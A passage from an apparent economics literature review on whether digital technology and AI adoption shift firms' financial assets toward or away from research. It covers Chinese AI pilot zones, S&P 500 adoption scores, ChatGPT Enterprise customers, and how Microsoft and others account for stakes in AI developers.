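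### Two mechanisms that the tests do not establish

Guo and colleagues propose that digital technology gives firms access to more kinds of long-term investment. To test this, they calculate long-term assets as a share of all financial assets:

$$\text{Long-term share} = \frac{\text{long-term assets}}{\text{short-term assets} + \text{long-term assets}}$$

The long-term share of financial assets rises by 8.4 percentage points after digital transformation, which the researchers take as evidence of wider investment channels. But they calculate this share entirely from the two outcomes they are trying to explain, short-term and long-term holdings. A firm with average holdings has 19.6% of its assets in short-term financial assets and 5.6% in long-term ones, so its long-term share is about 22%. Adding the estimated increases of 0.55 points for short-term holdings and 1.89 points for long-term holdings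 raises the share to 27%. Any regression in which long-term assets grow proportionally faster than short-term ones will tend to show a rising share, whatever the reason for the growth.

This explanation restates the increase it is meant to explain. The share could rise because a firm gained access to new investments, bought a supplier, or used up its cash while keeping its old stakes. A better test would check whether digital firms buy types of assets they have never held before.

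Guo and colleagues cannot consistently claim both that digital technology favours short-term assets and that it moves firms from short-term to long-term ones. If short-term assets grew proportionally faster, as in the first regression, the long-term share would fall slightly, from 22.1% to 21.8%.

In an appendix, they estimate how much of the effect passes through the long-term share. For long-term assets, all of it does. For short-term assets, this supposed mechanism lowers holdings by about 2.7 percentage points while other influences raise them by about 3.2, leaving the original increase of 0.5. These odd results come from how the share is calculated. Buying a stake raises both long-term assets and the long-term share, while adding cash raises short-term assets and lowers the share.

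The second proposed mechanism is better information, which Guo and colleagues argue helps digital firms waste less money on poor projects and put the savings into financial assets. They use each firm's growth prospects, debt, cash flow and past investment to predict how much it should invest in equipment, buildings and intangible assets, and they treat any investment above or below that amount as inefficient. This measure is crude because it would also classify extra spending on a factory for an excellent new product as inefficient.

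After digital transformation, the difference shrinks by 0.3 percentage points of assets. That may be a real improvement, but it does not explain the increase in financial assets. In the appendix, the part of the long-term effect that passes through inefficient investment is between zero and −0.01 percentage points, compared with a total effect of 1.9 points, and it would have to be positive to support the argument. Guo and colleagues count it as support because it is statistically significant. They find no effect through this channel for short-term assets.

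### Where the 2.4% comes from

In their literature review, Guo and colleagues write that US firms adopting AI "increased strategic financial asset holdings by an average of 2.4%" and that AI is positively linked to investment in "top-percentile innovation projects". They attribute both findings to the 2024 article by Babina and colleagues.

Neither finding is in the main text or the printed appendix of that article. Cash is the only financial asset among Babina and colleagues' variables, and they use it to predict AI hiring and as a control. They compare the top 10% and top 25% of firms by AI investment with the rest, but these are groups of firms, not innovation projects.

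The article also has an online appendix with 30 tables, which Babina and colleagues describe in the main text. The tables cover topics including other ways of measuring AI, results by industry, stock returns and checks on the university instrument. None of the descriptions mentions financial holdings.

Material on earlier versions is consistent with this. Columbia Business School's press release about the research, *Hiring Boost* (2020), leads with higher sales, market share and employment. The slides that Babina and colleagues presented in 2021 are about using job data to measure how much firms use AI. The team's related papers also cover other subjects. Babina and colleagues examine the make-up of the workforce in one, and Babina, Fedyk and colleagues study how AI investment affects a firm's exposure to market-wide risks in another.

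The figure might have appeared in an early draft, or in an online table without being mentioned in the article. Either would be surprising for a result about a separate type of investment. Babina and colleagues would also have had to define "strategic financial holdings" and explain how they measured them, but the article does neither.

The passage seems to come from a different draft, because its reference numbers don match the list. Guo and colleagues cite Babina and colleagues' article as number 30, but it is number 4 in their list, and number 30 is a Chinese paper on statistical methods. The same passage cites numbers 65 and 68, although the list ends at 49. Elsewhere, Guo and colleagues cite the article as an example of measuring digital technology by the ratio of software and patents to total assets, but Babina and colleagues count AI workers. These mistakes show that nobody checked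 the passage carefully against its sources, though they don't show who first wrote down the 2.4%.

Even if the 2.4% figure had a source, its meaning would be unclear. A firm with 5.6% of its assets in long-term holdings would have about 5.7% after a relative increase of 2.4%, but 8.0% after an increase of 2.4 percentage points. Guo and colleagues do not say which they mean, how much AI adoption produces the increase, or how many years it takes.

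Guo and colleagues' estimates for short-term and long-term assets coincidentally add up to 2.44 percentage points, which readers could mistake for confirmation of a 2.4% rise in strategic holdings at American firms. Their estimates are for digital technology at Chinese firms, and more than a fifth of the total is short-term assets, mostly cash. Without a traceable source, the 2.4% should not count as evidence about AI.

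### Other findings in the same passage

The literature review contains another doubtful figure besides the 2.4%. In the same passage, Guo and colleagues say that Begenau, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2018) measured US firms' use of big data from text, and that these firms moved into riskier, higher-yielding assets and raised their risk-adjusted returns by 12%.

*Big Data in Finance and the Growth of Large Firms* uses a theoretical model to examine whether large firms can raise money more cheaply as investors get better at processing data to judge firms. It does not study how companies manage their own financial assets.

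Guo and colleagues also attribute different findings to the article in different places. When they describe their first mechanism, they cite it as evidence that a data platform at Citi, the American bank, makes long-term investment 41% more accurate and raises the long-term share of financial assets by 2.3 percentage points. When they discuss their results, they present the 41% as a general effect of big data. They attribute two separate results to Balyuk and Davydenko (2024) as well, one on long-term bank loans and one on investment portfolios in 40 countries, although that article is about online lending.

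These errors weaken the explanation for the estimates for Chinese firms but do not change the estimates themselves, which come from company accounts and annual reports. Guo and colleagues rely on such figures to argue that better data leads companies to invest in long-term financial assets, but their own tests do not support that argument. The increase in these assets may be real, but it could just as well come from digital firms buying stakes in technology companies, letting out property they no longer need, or investing the money from a share sale.

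## Chinese AI pilot zones and fewer financial assets

Guo and colleagues found that Chinese firms held more financial assets as they became more digital. By contrast, Feng (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Financial Asset Allocation* that manufacturers in areas the government chose as AI pilot zones cut their financial assets and spent more on research.

Chinese policymakers want both changes. They have worried for years about companies moving "from the real to the virtual", a common Chinese phrase for financialisation. Zhou reports that financial assets rose from 0.72% of listed non-financial firms' total assets in 2009 to 3.84% in 2018. Many economists, writing mostly in Chinese, have since asked whether new technology can reverse the trend.

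### What the zones offer

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began approving "national AI innovation and application pilot zones" in 2019, and there were 11 by the end of 2022. *AI Application and the Diversification of Firms' Customers* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists the zones' dates and plans.

| Approved | Zone | Examples of what it planned |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Pudong (Shanghai) | A data exchange, new AI products |
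| October 2019 | Jinan and Qingdao (one joint zone) | AI in manufacturing, medicine and rail transport |
| October 2019 | Shenzhen | AI in health care, finance and supply chains |
| February 2021 | Beijing | Computing centres, shared data |
| February 2021 | Binhai (Tianjin) | Smart ports and factories |
| February 2021 | Hangzhou | AI in city management and manufacturing |
| February 2021 | Guangzhou | Computer vision, smart devices |
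| February 2021 | Chengdu | AI in traditional industries |
| October 2022 | Nanjing, Changsha, Wuhan | Computing centres, AI in manufacturing |

The plans describe shared facilities and places to try out AI, with no standard grant to each firm. Such a place is called an "application scenario" in Chinese. In the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's *List of Demands for the Third Batch of AI Application Scenarios*, for example, a shipbuilder in Pudong asks for a machine vision system that can find surface defects in steel plates. The commission chose nine organisations for pilots and told them in a 2020 notice to secure the construction money themselves. An AI supplier could gain a customer this way, and the shipbuilder could gain a better inspection system, without either receiving a subsidy.

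Firms in the zones used more AI. Zhong and colleagues compare manufacturers inside and outside the zones from 2016 to 2022. After approval, those inside increased their robot use more, and the number of AI keywords in their annual reports rose by about 1.4 more per firm. This check matters because the zone studies do not measure AI adoption directly. A manufacturer in Shenzhen counts as treated from the policy date even if it never uses AI, so the estimates describe the average effect of being in a zone, which is probably smaller than the effect of adopting AI.

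### Manufacturers inside and outside the zones

Feng compares A-share manufacturers inside and outside the zones from 2011 to 2021, using a staggered difference-in-differences design. Financial assets fell significantly in the zones. The abstract does not give the size of the fall, which could be a small fraction of a percentage point of total assets or several points.

This is a short-run result, because the data end in 2021, the year the ministry approved five of the eight zones that could have had any effect. Firms in those five have less than a year of data after approval, and even firms in Pudong have less than three years. A manufacturer can sell securities within months, but developing a new product or building a factory takes longer, so the fall in financial assets could appear in the data well before most of what the firm did with the money.

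The fall was larger at firms with a more skilled workforce and at firms with less specialised assets. Both results make sense if the policy works through AI. Skilled staff can start using new software sooner, and general-purpose machines are easier to fit into a reorganised factory than machines built for a single product.

Feng proposes two channels through which the zones could reduce firms' financial assets. The first is returns, since the zones raised manufacturers' total factor productivity. The second is financing, since firms need less precautionary saving when credit is easier to get.

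Zhong and colleagues, who study how widely firms spread their sales among customers, provide separate evidence for both. After the zones were approved, profit margins there rose by about 0.7 percentage points relative to margins elsewhere. Their index of how little investors know about a firm, based on trading in its shares, also fell. Better-informed investors should be more willing to provide money. But these results, like Feng's, only establish that productivity, margins and access to finance improved in the zones, not how much each contributed to the fall in financial assets.

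It is harder to attribute the effect to the zones alone because the government was setting up a second national programme, the "new generation AI innovation and development pilot zones", at the same time. According to *The timeline and key priorities for establishing China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Beijing joined that programme in February 2019 and Shanghai in May 2019, so Pudong entered both programmes in the same month. Beijing's manufacturers were in the second programme for two years while still in Feng's comparison group, which would tend to make the estimated effect too small.

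### Did the money go into research?

Feng finds that companies in the pilot zones spent more on research as their financial assets fell. No other study of AI policy comes closer to showing that companies moved money from financial assets to innovation.

Other studies support the finding on research. Zhong and colleagues find that applications for invention patents rose by about 13% in the zones relative to elsewhere. *How AI Becomes Embedded in Firms' Technological Innovation under Policy Guidance* (2026) finds that the second national programme increased firms' innovation spending and made their research more efficient. Ding (2025), in *How AI Policy Improves Firms' Capacity for Intelligent Innovation*, studies AI policies more generally from 2010 to 2022 and finds that financing became easier and research spending rose. These results also count against the idea that AI crowds out research,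 at least where government policy encourages the use of AI.

However, a rise in research and a fall in financial assets do not establish that one paid for the other. A direct test would have to follow all the money that enters and leaves the firm in a year:

$$C + B = R + K + F + D + \Delta M$$

On the left, $C$ is cash from operations before research spending and $B$ is net new borrowing and share sales. On the right, $R$ is research spending, $K$ is spending on equipment and buildings, $F$ is purchases of financial assets minus sales of them, $D$ is dividends, and $\Delta M$ is the change in cash.

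Suppose a manufacturer in a new zone sells 20 million yuan of securities, so $F$ falls by 20. It uses 5 million of the proceeds to increase research spending and the other 15 million to buy more machines. Another manufacturer also sells 20 million yuan of securities, but it pays out all the proceeds as dividends and borrows 5 million to increase research spending. Both firms end up with fewer financial assets and higher research spending, although the second put none of the proceeds into its own business.

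A researcher could tell these cases apart by estimating the effect of the zones on every term in the equation, using the same firms and years and dividing each term by the firm's total assets before the zone began, so that the estimates would have to add up. Measuring $F$ from purchases and sales would also exclude changes in market prices, and splitting it into traded securities and equity stakes would show what happened to strategic holdings. This test could not trace a particular yuan, because money is interchangeable, but it would show whether research gained a larger share of the total.

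### Other studies that find a fall

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) find in *Digital transformation and corporate financialization* that digital transformation reduces financialisation among firms listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. They attribute this to a stronger main business, more research, and lower agency costs (the losses owners suffer when managers pursue their own interests). A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit may prefer a quick gain on securities to a slow investment in a product, and digital records make such choices easier for owners to notice.

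They conclude that the boom in digital technology is not a bubble. The result is weak evidence for that, because firms in a technology bubble would spend too much on the technology itself, which could also leave them with fewer financial assets.

Li, Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Data Assets and Corporate Financialization*, give the most detailed figures. They score firms' annual reports for 221 terms related to data, such as "data platform", and use 44,751 observations of non-financial firms from 2007 to 2023. The estimates below show the difference, in percentage points of total assets, associated with a score one standard deviation higher. They include firm and year effects.

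| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| All financial assets in their measure | −0.17 |
| Financial assets held for trading | −0.18 |
| Research spending | +0.08 |

For a firm with assets of 1 billion yuan, that means holding 1.7 million yuan less in financial assets and spending about 0.8 million more a year on research. The fall in financial assets is about 4% of the average holding. It comes entirely from assets held for trading, while bonds held to maturity, available-for-sale assets and investment property do not change significantly. The fall appears only in high-technology industries, and it shrinks by about a third when Li and colleagues control for new rules on asset management.

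The two main results fit a move from short-term securities to research, but the figures for equipment do not fit a general return to the firm's own business. Li and colleagues say that data assets promote such investment by restraining financialisation. Their regression for capital expenditure has a coefficient of −0.059 on the data score and 0.473 on the data score multiplied by the financial share. At the average firm, where the financial share is 0.041, the combined effect is

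$$-0.059 + 0.473 \times 0.041 \approx -0.04,$$

so more data goes with slightly less capital expenditure. The effect turns positive only at firms with more than about 12% of their assets in financial form, three times the average.

Several other studies also find lower financialisation. Niu and Zou (2024), in *Revitalization of the Real Economy*, find that a government programme of smart-manufacturing pilots reduced financialisation among A-share manufacturers from 2011 to 2021, partly by encouraging innovation investment. Zhao, Shan and Wang (2023), in *Digital Transformation and the Return from the Virtual to the Real*, find that it fell at firms outside finance and property, especially private and smaller ones. Li and colleagues also cite Fang and Ju (2024), who attribute the reduction to better use of information in *Digital transformation and corporate financialization in emerging markets*.

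*The Impact of Digital Transformation on Excessive Financialization in the Real Economy* (2024) is less reliable. It estimates how many financial assets each firm should hold and counts anything above that as excessive. In the main result, a one-point rise in the digital index lowers the probability of excessive holdings by 2.5 percentage points. But when the researchers match digital firms with similar ones, the effect is significantly positive, yet they still describe it as a reduction.

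### Why the signs differ

Some studies find a rise rather than a fall. Wu and Lu (2023), in *Corporate digital transformation and financialization*, find that digital transformation increased financialisation at Chinese listed firms from 2007 to 2021, particularly where agency costs were high. Huang and Xu (2024), in *Has the development of the digital economy increased corporate financial asset holdings?*, also find a rise when they study "Broadband China", a policy that improved networks in 117 cities from 2014 to 2016. By contrast, Chang, Nie and Li, in *The Impact of Fintech Innovation on the Financialisation of Small and Medium Manufacturers*, find that short-term holdings fell in pilot cities for combining technology and finance, while long-term holdings showed no clear change.

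| Study | What changes | Firms | Financial assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng | AI pilot zones | Manufacturers | Fall |
| Niu and Zou | Smart-manufacturing pilots | Manufacturers | Fall |
| Chang and colleagues | Technology-finance pilot cities | Small and medium manufacturers | Fall, in short-term assets |
| Li and colleagues | Words about data | Non-financial firms | Fall, in trading assets |
| Yang, Pu and colleagues | Digital transformation | Listed firms | Fall |
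| Wu and Lu | Digital transformation | Listed firms | Rise |
| Huang and Xu | Broadband pilot cities | Listed firms | Rise |
| Guo and colleagues | Digital words | All sectors | Rise, mostly in long-term assets |

One possible reason the findings differ is that some studies use a policy that applies to a place, while others use the words in firms' own reports. A manufacturer does not decide when the ministry approves its city, but it writes its own annual report, and mentioning a new stake in a digital company there can raise its digital score. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues use firms' words and find a fall, while Huang and Xu use a policy for places and find a rise.

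The type of firm fits the pattern better, as all three studies limited to manufacturers find a fall in financial assets. AI can raise returns on a manufacturer's production line, and many of the zones' plans are about manufacturing. A trading or service company may have fewer such uses for its money. But all three studies also examine government programmes, so the table cannot separate the effect of being a manufacturer from that of being in a programme.

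The most convincing explanation is that the studies count different assets. Li and colleagues add up trading assets, derivatives, loans, available-for-sale assets, bonds held to maturity and investment property. This is a common formula in Chinese research, and it leaves out both cash and long-term equity investments. Guo and colleagues include both. The same accounts can therefore produce opposite results, as in this hypothetical manufacturer with total assets of 1,000 million yuan:

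| Million yuan | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 140 | 175 |
| Securities held for trading | 60 | 30 |
| Long-term equity stakes | 50 | 70 |
| Share by the formula of Li and colleagues | 6% | 3% |
| Short-term share by the measure of Guo and colleagues | 20% | 20.5% |
| Long-term share by the measure of Guo and colleagues | 5% | 7% |

If a firm sold half its traded securities and bought more equity stakes, one study would report a large fall in financialisation, and the other a rise in financial assets of both kinds. If Feng's total follows the common formula, the fall in the pilot zones is almost no evidence of how strategic holdings changed, and they could have risen at the same time.

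Studies that split financial holdings by maturity are inconclusive. Chang and colleagues find the fall in short-term assets, but *Digital Finance and Firms' Return from the Virtual to the Real* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2021) finds that the spread of digital finance reduced long-term assets more than short-term ones.

The signs could also differ for an economic reason, because easier financing can either raise or lower a firm's financial assets. Huang and Xu explain that the direction depends on why the firm holds them. A firm that keeps them as a reserve can hold fewer when credit is easier, while a firm that buys them for profit has more money to buy them with. They find that the second effect was stronger under Broadband China. Wen, Zhang and Dong (2024), in *Impact of Sci-Tech Finance on the Financialization of Entity Enterprises*, likewise find that finance for technology eased firms'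 access to money and increased their financial assets.

Zhou finds that precaution was a weaker motive than profit-seeking for Chinese firms to hold financial assets from 2008 to 2018, which is a problem for Feng's financing channel. Some firms acted as unofficial banks, borrowing cheaply and lending the money at a higher rate. At firms like these, easier credit alone should have raised financial assets. The fall in financial assets in the pilot zones therefore makes more sense if AI also raised the return on manufacturing enough to compete with securities. Better returns may not be enough on their own either. Niu and Zou find no clear effect of the smart-manufacturing pilots at firms with severe financing constraints, perhaps because a firm that cannot borrow will keep its reserve even when its factory offers a better return.

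## Large US companies since 2022: AI use, spending and stakes in AI developers

Most of the American evidence on innovation predates ChatGPT. Two studies from the summer of 2026 cover the years since. They show what kind of company adopts AI and how some of its spending compares with that of other companies, but neither tests whether adoption changes research budgets or financial holdings. The United States has the clearest examples of strategic financial holdings, because several of its largest companies own stakes in AI developers.

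### Five levels of adoption in the S&P 500

The Standard and Poor's 500 (S&P 500) is an index of about 500 large US listed companies. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, score 510 companies from the index for each year from 2016 to 2025. They use about 50 keywords to find the paragraphs on AI in each annual report, then have a language model, GPT-5-mini, assign one of five scores based on those paragraphs.

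| Score | What the annual report describes | Example from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No current use of AI | Everest, an insurer, mentions only the cost of future regulation |
| 2 | Exploration or early steps | Best Buy trains its staff in AI |
| 3 | AI in particular products or processes | Fiserv uses AI in customer service and against fraud |
| 4 | AI in production, with expected savings or revenue | FedEx uses AI to make its operations more efficient |
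| 5 | AI at the core of strategy and financial performance | Meta uses AI to rank content and target advertising |

Yu and colleagues call a score of 5 "deep integration", or deep adoption. The method has an advantage over counting words because a report that mentions AI twenty times as a legal risk still scores 1.

| Share of firms with a score of 5 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 13.5% | 50.0% |
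| Finance | 0% | 3.8% |
| All other sectors | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| All firms | 3.1% | 11.4% |

Across the whole index, deep adoption rose from 3.1% to 11.4%, and a further 10% of firms scored 4 in 2025. The rise from 1% to 5.7% highlighted in the study's conclusion covers only firms outside technology and finance.

Technology firms made up about two-thirds of the deep adopters in 2025. Yu and colleagues' introduction gives the same share for all firms scoring 4 or 5, but their yearly figures imply about 44% for that larger group. In either group, a large share of the S&P 500's "AI adopters" make or sell technology.

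The scores' industry averages have a correlation of 0.76 with a Census Bureau survey of AI use, and of 0.87 with the share of firms that paid for AI products in 2025 through Ramp, a payments company. The scores of individual firms are less convincing. Apple, Netflix and Caterpillar score 1 in all ten years, although Babina and colleagues use Caterpillar's "smart" machinery as an example of AI in products. Tyson Foods falls from 4 in 2023 to 1 in 2024, but it seems unlikely that a company would abandon AI so completely within a year. Best Buy's score for 2024 is 2 in one of the study's tables and 1 in another. Some of these scores probably reflect what a company chose to write about that year more than its actual use of AI.

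### Profits, staff and capital spending

Yu and colleagues relate the scores to five outcomes from company accounts. Their main regression includes firm and year fixed effects, and they describe all its results as correlations. The table gives the difference in each outcome associated with a score of 5 rather than 1.

| Outcome | Firms outside technology | Technology firms |
|---|---|---|
| Net profit margin | +12.6 percentage points | +5.0 percentage points |
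| Capital expenditure / revenue | −1.5 percentage points | −0.3 percentage points |
| Employees | +22% | +44% |
| Revenue per employee | No difference | −7% |

Outside technology, firms appear to have grown without shifting toward equipment. If a firm has 22% more employees and the same revenue per employee, its revenue is also about 22% higher. Capital expenditure has probably grown at a broadly similar rate, since it shows no significant change relative to revenue. This agrees with Acharya and colleagues' findings for the three years after firms installed AI software. However, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the change in capital expenditure runs from a fall of about 3.9% of revenue to a rise of about 0.9%, and the average firm spends only 8% of revenue.

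Like Waddell and Weitz, Yu and colleagues point to companies renting AI as the reason capital expenditure does not rise. The few companies that do build data centres have very large spending plans. For 2026, Alphabet expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital projects, and Amazon about $200 billion.

In the table, deep AI adoption outside technology goes with a profit margin 12.6 points higher, while firms that were only trying out AI (a score of 3) had margins 2.7 points lower than those with a score of 1. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a J-curve, with costs first and profits later. The average margin in the sample is 12%, so a difference of 12.6 points would go with roughly a doubling of profitability.

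A single company, Moderna, may explain much of this pattern. The lowest margin in the data is −854%, for a firm with a score of 3. Moderna also had a score of 3 in 2019, when it lost $514 million on revenue of $60 million, which gives the same margin. In 2021, when its Covid vaccine brought in very large profits, its score was 5. Moderna never scores 1, so in a regression with firm effects its recovery lowers the estimate for a score of 3 and raises the estimate for a score of 5. Only 19 firms outside technology reached the highest score, so one swing of this size could greatly affect the results. Yu and colleagues remove two unusual firms from their analysis of market value, but they report no similar check for profit margins.

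The result for market value is also fragile. Among technology firms, deep adoption is associated with a market-to-book ratio about 17% higher, but this comparison includes a period when investors were bidding up the whole technology sector. When Yu and colleagues compare firms only with others in the same sector and year, the estimate is about −15%. Investors may have rewarded companies for being in technology, whether or not they used AI more deeply than their competitors.

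The study has no results for research spending, cash or financial investments, so flat capital expenditure does not show whether companies shifted spending toward research.

### The companies that buy ChatGPT Enterprise

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of what some companies buy, rather than on what they write about AI in annual reports. It covers ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that an organisation manages centrally for its staff, from January 2024 to March 2026. Chatterji, Holtz and their colleagues all work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, which explains their access to the data and gives them a stake in the subject.

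Chatterji and colleagues link customers to company financial accounts by matching each ChatGPT Enterprise account to a ticker, the short code that identifies a listed company's shares. People compiled some of the matches, and a language model helped with the rest. The researchers then take a random sample of the matched customers so that readers cannot work out how many large customers OpenAI has. This leaves 417 tickers with usage in a year for which financial accounts are available, compared with 11,784 that have no ChatGPT Enterprise account.

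Companies in the second group may well use AI from Google, Anthropic or Microsoft. Chatterji and colleagues remove known customers of some other OpenAI products from the group, but they cannot see other developers' sales. They therefore compare OpenAI's enterprise customers with everyone else, which probably understates how much AI users differ from non-users.

The customers are much larger than other listed companies, as the medians for 2024 show.

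| Median in 2024 | ChatGPT Enterprise customers | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Research spending | $113 million | $9.9 million |
| Property and equipment | $271 million | $44 million |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |

Median research spending and median revenue are both about eleven times as high among customers as among other firms, so these medians are little evidence that customers spend a larger share of their revenue on research. Customers do spend more per employee. Dividing median research spending by the median number of employees gives about $39,000 for customers and $23,000 for other firms. This comparison is rough, because the firm with the median research spending may not be the one with the median number of employees.

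### Past investment as a predictor of adoption

Chatterji and colleagues test this more carefully with regressions. They estimate how much each firm had accumulated by 2021 in three kinds of investment: research and development, software that the firm recorded as an asset, and selling, general and administrative expenses. These expenses include marketing, management and head-office staff, and economists often use them as a rough measure of investment in the organisation itself.

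For the first two, they build up a stock from yearly spending:

$$K_t = (1-\delta)K_{t-1} + S_t$$

Here $S_t$ is spending in year $t$, $K_t$ is the accumulated stock, and $\delta$ is the share that becomes obsolete each year. $\delta$ is set at 15% for research and 20% for selling, general and administrative expenses. A firm that has always spent $10 million a year on research would have a stock of about $67 million, because at that level the yearly loss of 15% equals the new spending. Software doesn't require this calculation because its value is already in the accounts.

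They then estimate the probability that a firm became a customer in its 2024 or 2025 financial year:

$$Adopt_{it} = \beta \ln\left(1 + \frac{K_{i,2021}}{L_i}\right) + \gamma X_{i,t-1} + \delta_t + \lambda_s + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$Adopt_{it}$ is 1 in the year when firm $i$ first adopts ChatGPT Enterprise and 0 for firms without an account. $L_i$ is the number of employees. The controls $X$ are from the year before and include revenue, total assets and physical capital per employee, and the size of the workforce. The other terms are year effects, industry effects and the error term. Each kind of investment has its own regression, and the table gives the coefficient $\beta$ with its standard error in brackets.

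| Stock per employee in 2021 | All firms | Without technology and research-heavy sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, general and administrative | 0.020 (0.005) | 0.010 (0.007) |
| Research and development | 0.004 (0.001) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Capitalised software | 0.008 (0.003) | 0.006 (0.006) |

All three coefficients are positive, and all are significant in the full sample. A firm with twice the stock of selling, general and administrative spending per employee was about 1.4 percentage points more likely to adopt AI (0.020 × ln 2). The equivalent figures are about 0.6 points for software and 0.3 points for research.

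The first of these links has the largest coefficient, and Chatterji and colleagues describe it as the strongest and most robust. However, it is no longer significant when the technology and research-heavy sectors are excluded. Of the three, only the link with research remains significant in that sample.

The small coefficient for research is also misleading. Many listed companies report no research spending, and the regression assigns them a stock of zero. Going from zero to a stock of $10,000 per employee raises the predicted probability of being a customer by about 3.7 percentage points (0.004 × ln 10,001), which is large in a sample where only 3% or 4% of the tickers belong to customers. The estimate may therefore reflect whether a firm does research more than how much it spends. Because the study includes only a sample of OpenAI's customers, the true differences in percentage points are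 probably larger.

The stocks are from 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT Enterprise cannot have caused them. In these regressions, past investment predicts AI adoption. The estimates do not measure how research budgets changed after a firm signed up. Comparing the research spending of AI users and non-users in 2025 could mislead, because the users already invested more before they had the product.

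The controls also provide weak evidence about financial assets. In a separate regression without the three stocks, firms with more total assets per employee were more likely to adopt, while those with more physical capital per employee were less likely to. Among firms with the same physical capital per employee, adopters therefore tended to have more other assets per employee. These could be cash, securities or stakes in other firms, but also inventory, unpaid customer bills or goodwill, the premium that a company pays when it buys another. Chatterji and colleagues do not report cash or equity stakes separately. The link with total assets is also no longer significant once the regression includes the stock of selling, general and administrative spending.

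### What companies use the subscription for

A company that pays for ChatGPT Enterprise is not necessarily investing in innovation. Chatterji and colleagues use software to sort about 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations into 60 kinds of task. The messages were sent six months after each organisation adopted ChatGPT Enterprise. More than half of the people active in a given week used it for documentation or technical writing, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. Drafting messages, looking up facts, and legal and financial questions were also common. At the average organisation, engineers and other technical staff made up only about 11% of weekly users, though many job titles were missing or impossible to classify.

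Most of this AI use is everyday office work, but some of it supports research. If a firm's chemists use ChatGPT to search the literature and its sales staff use it to write emails, one subscription covers both, and the firm is unlikely to separate the two uses in its accounts. Counting all AI fees as research spending would overstate investment in innovation, and leaving them all out would understate it.

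Spending on use can also grow long after a company adopts AI. The amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organisations that had already adopted it by June 2025. A yes-or-no measure of adoption, like the one Acharya and colleagues use, would not capture this growth.

### Stakes in AI developers

Some large suppliers of AI also hold strategic stakes in its developers. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (the owner of Google) and Nvidia have all invested in AI developers or announced commitments to do so, and each sells something that the developers need.

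| Investor | Developer | Investment | What the investor supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27%, after conversion of all interests into shares | Cloud computing |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Announced, up to $5 billion | Cloud computing |
| Amazon | Anthropic | Convertible notes, some now nonvoting preferred stock | Cloud computing and chips |
| Alphabet | Anthropic | Minority stake | Cloud computing and chips |
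| Nvidia | Anthropic | Announced, up to $10 billion | Chips |

The two announced amounts come from invest24, a website that collects company news. They are the most the companies agreed to invest, and the companies may have paid less so far.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is the best documented. Microsoft committed $13 billion and had paid $11.6 billion of it by September 2025, according to the quarterly filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. When OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, Microsoft valued its stake at about $135 billion, a figure AJC (2026) also gives. That is more than eleven times what Microsoft had paid.

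Microsoft's balance sheet listed $27.2 billion in equity and other investments in June 2026, excluding debt. Even if all of that were OpenAI, the recorded value would be about a fifth of the $135 billion. Using the balance sheet to measure strategic holdings would therefore miss most of the value of one of the largest corporate stakes in AI.

The gap arises because the equity method does not reflect the price other investors would pay for the shares. For a smaller stake in a private company, US rules usually allow the holder to record the shares at cost and revalue them when similar shares sell at a new price. Minority stakes like Alphabet's and Nvidia's normally fall under this rule.

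The choice of rule can greatly change the recorded value of a stake. In a hypothetical case, a company pays 10 for 20% of a developer with net assets of 50. During the next year, the developer loses 20, and an outside investor buys some existing shares at three times the price the company paid. Under the equity method, the company subtracts its share of the loss, 4, and records the stake at 6. Under the other rule, it uses the new share price and records the stake at 30.

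If a company classifies convertible notes such as Amazon's as available for sale, it records them at their estimated market value but keeps the gains out of its profit until it sells or converts them. After conversion, the same investment in the developer appears as shares instead of debt, even though the company has put in no new money.

### Gains without new money

The equity method can also produce large gains when the investor's share of the company shrinks. Suppose an investor owns 40% of a developer with net assets of 100, and records the stake at 40. New investors then pay the developer 300 for new shares, which reduces the first investor's share to 30%. The developer now has net assets of 400, so the first investor records its stake at 120, a gain of 80, without having invested any more money.

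Microsoft recorded net gains of $5.9 billion on OpenAI in the nine months to March 2026, mostly from dilution of this kind, according to a summary of its filing on bubbles.town. In the same period a year earlier, it recorded net losses of $2.7 billion. By the end of March 2026 it had paid $11.8 billion into OpenAI, only $0.2 billion more than six months earlier.

The effect of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI on its profit changed sharply from quarter to quarter. The investment reduced net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025 and raised it by $0.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release. Net income grew by 32% between those two quarters, or by 18% excluding the investment. In the quarter to December 2025, which included the reorganisation, net income was $38.5 billion, or $30.9 billion excluding the investment. In a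 study that relates AI use to profits or to the recorded value of holdings, changes like these could easily look like an effect of using AI.

### The investor as supplier

Companies with stakes in AI developers also make large sales to them. As part of the 2025 reorganisation, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the financial year to June 2026 and $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue that quarter. Bishop (2026) points out in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this was more than Microsoft earned in the quarter from Xbox or from search and advertising.

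Three months of sales to OpenAI thus brought in almost as much as Microsoft had paid for its stake over several years. Not all of this revenue is profit, because Microsoft has to build and run the data centres. It also has to collect the money, and OpenAI owed it $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion three months earlier. Even so, it would be hard to judge the investment without counting the sales that came with it.

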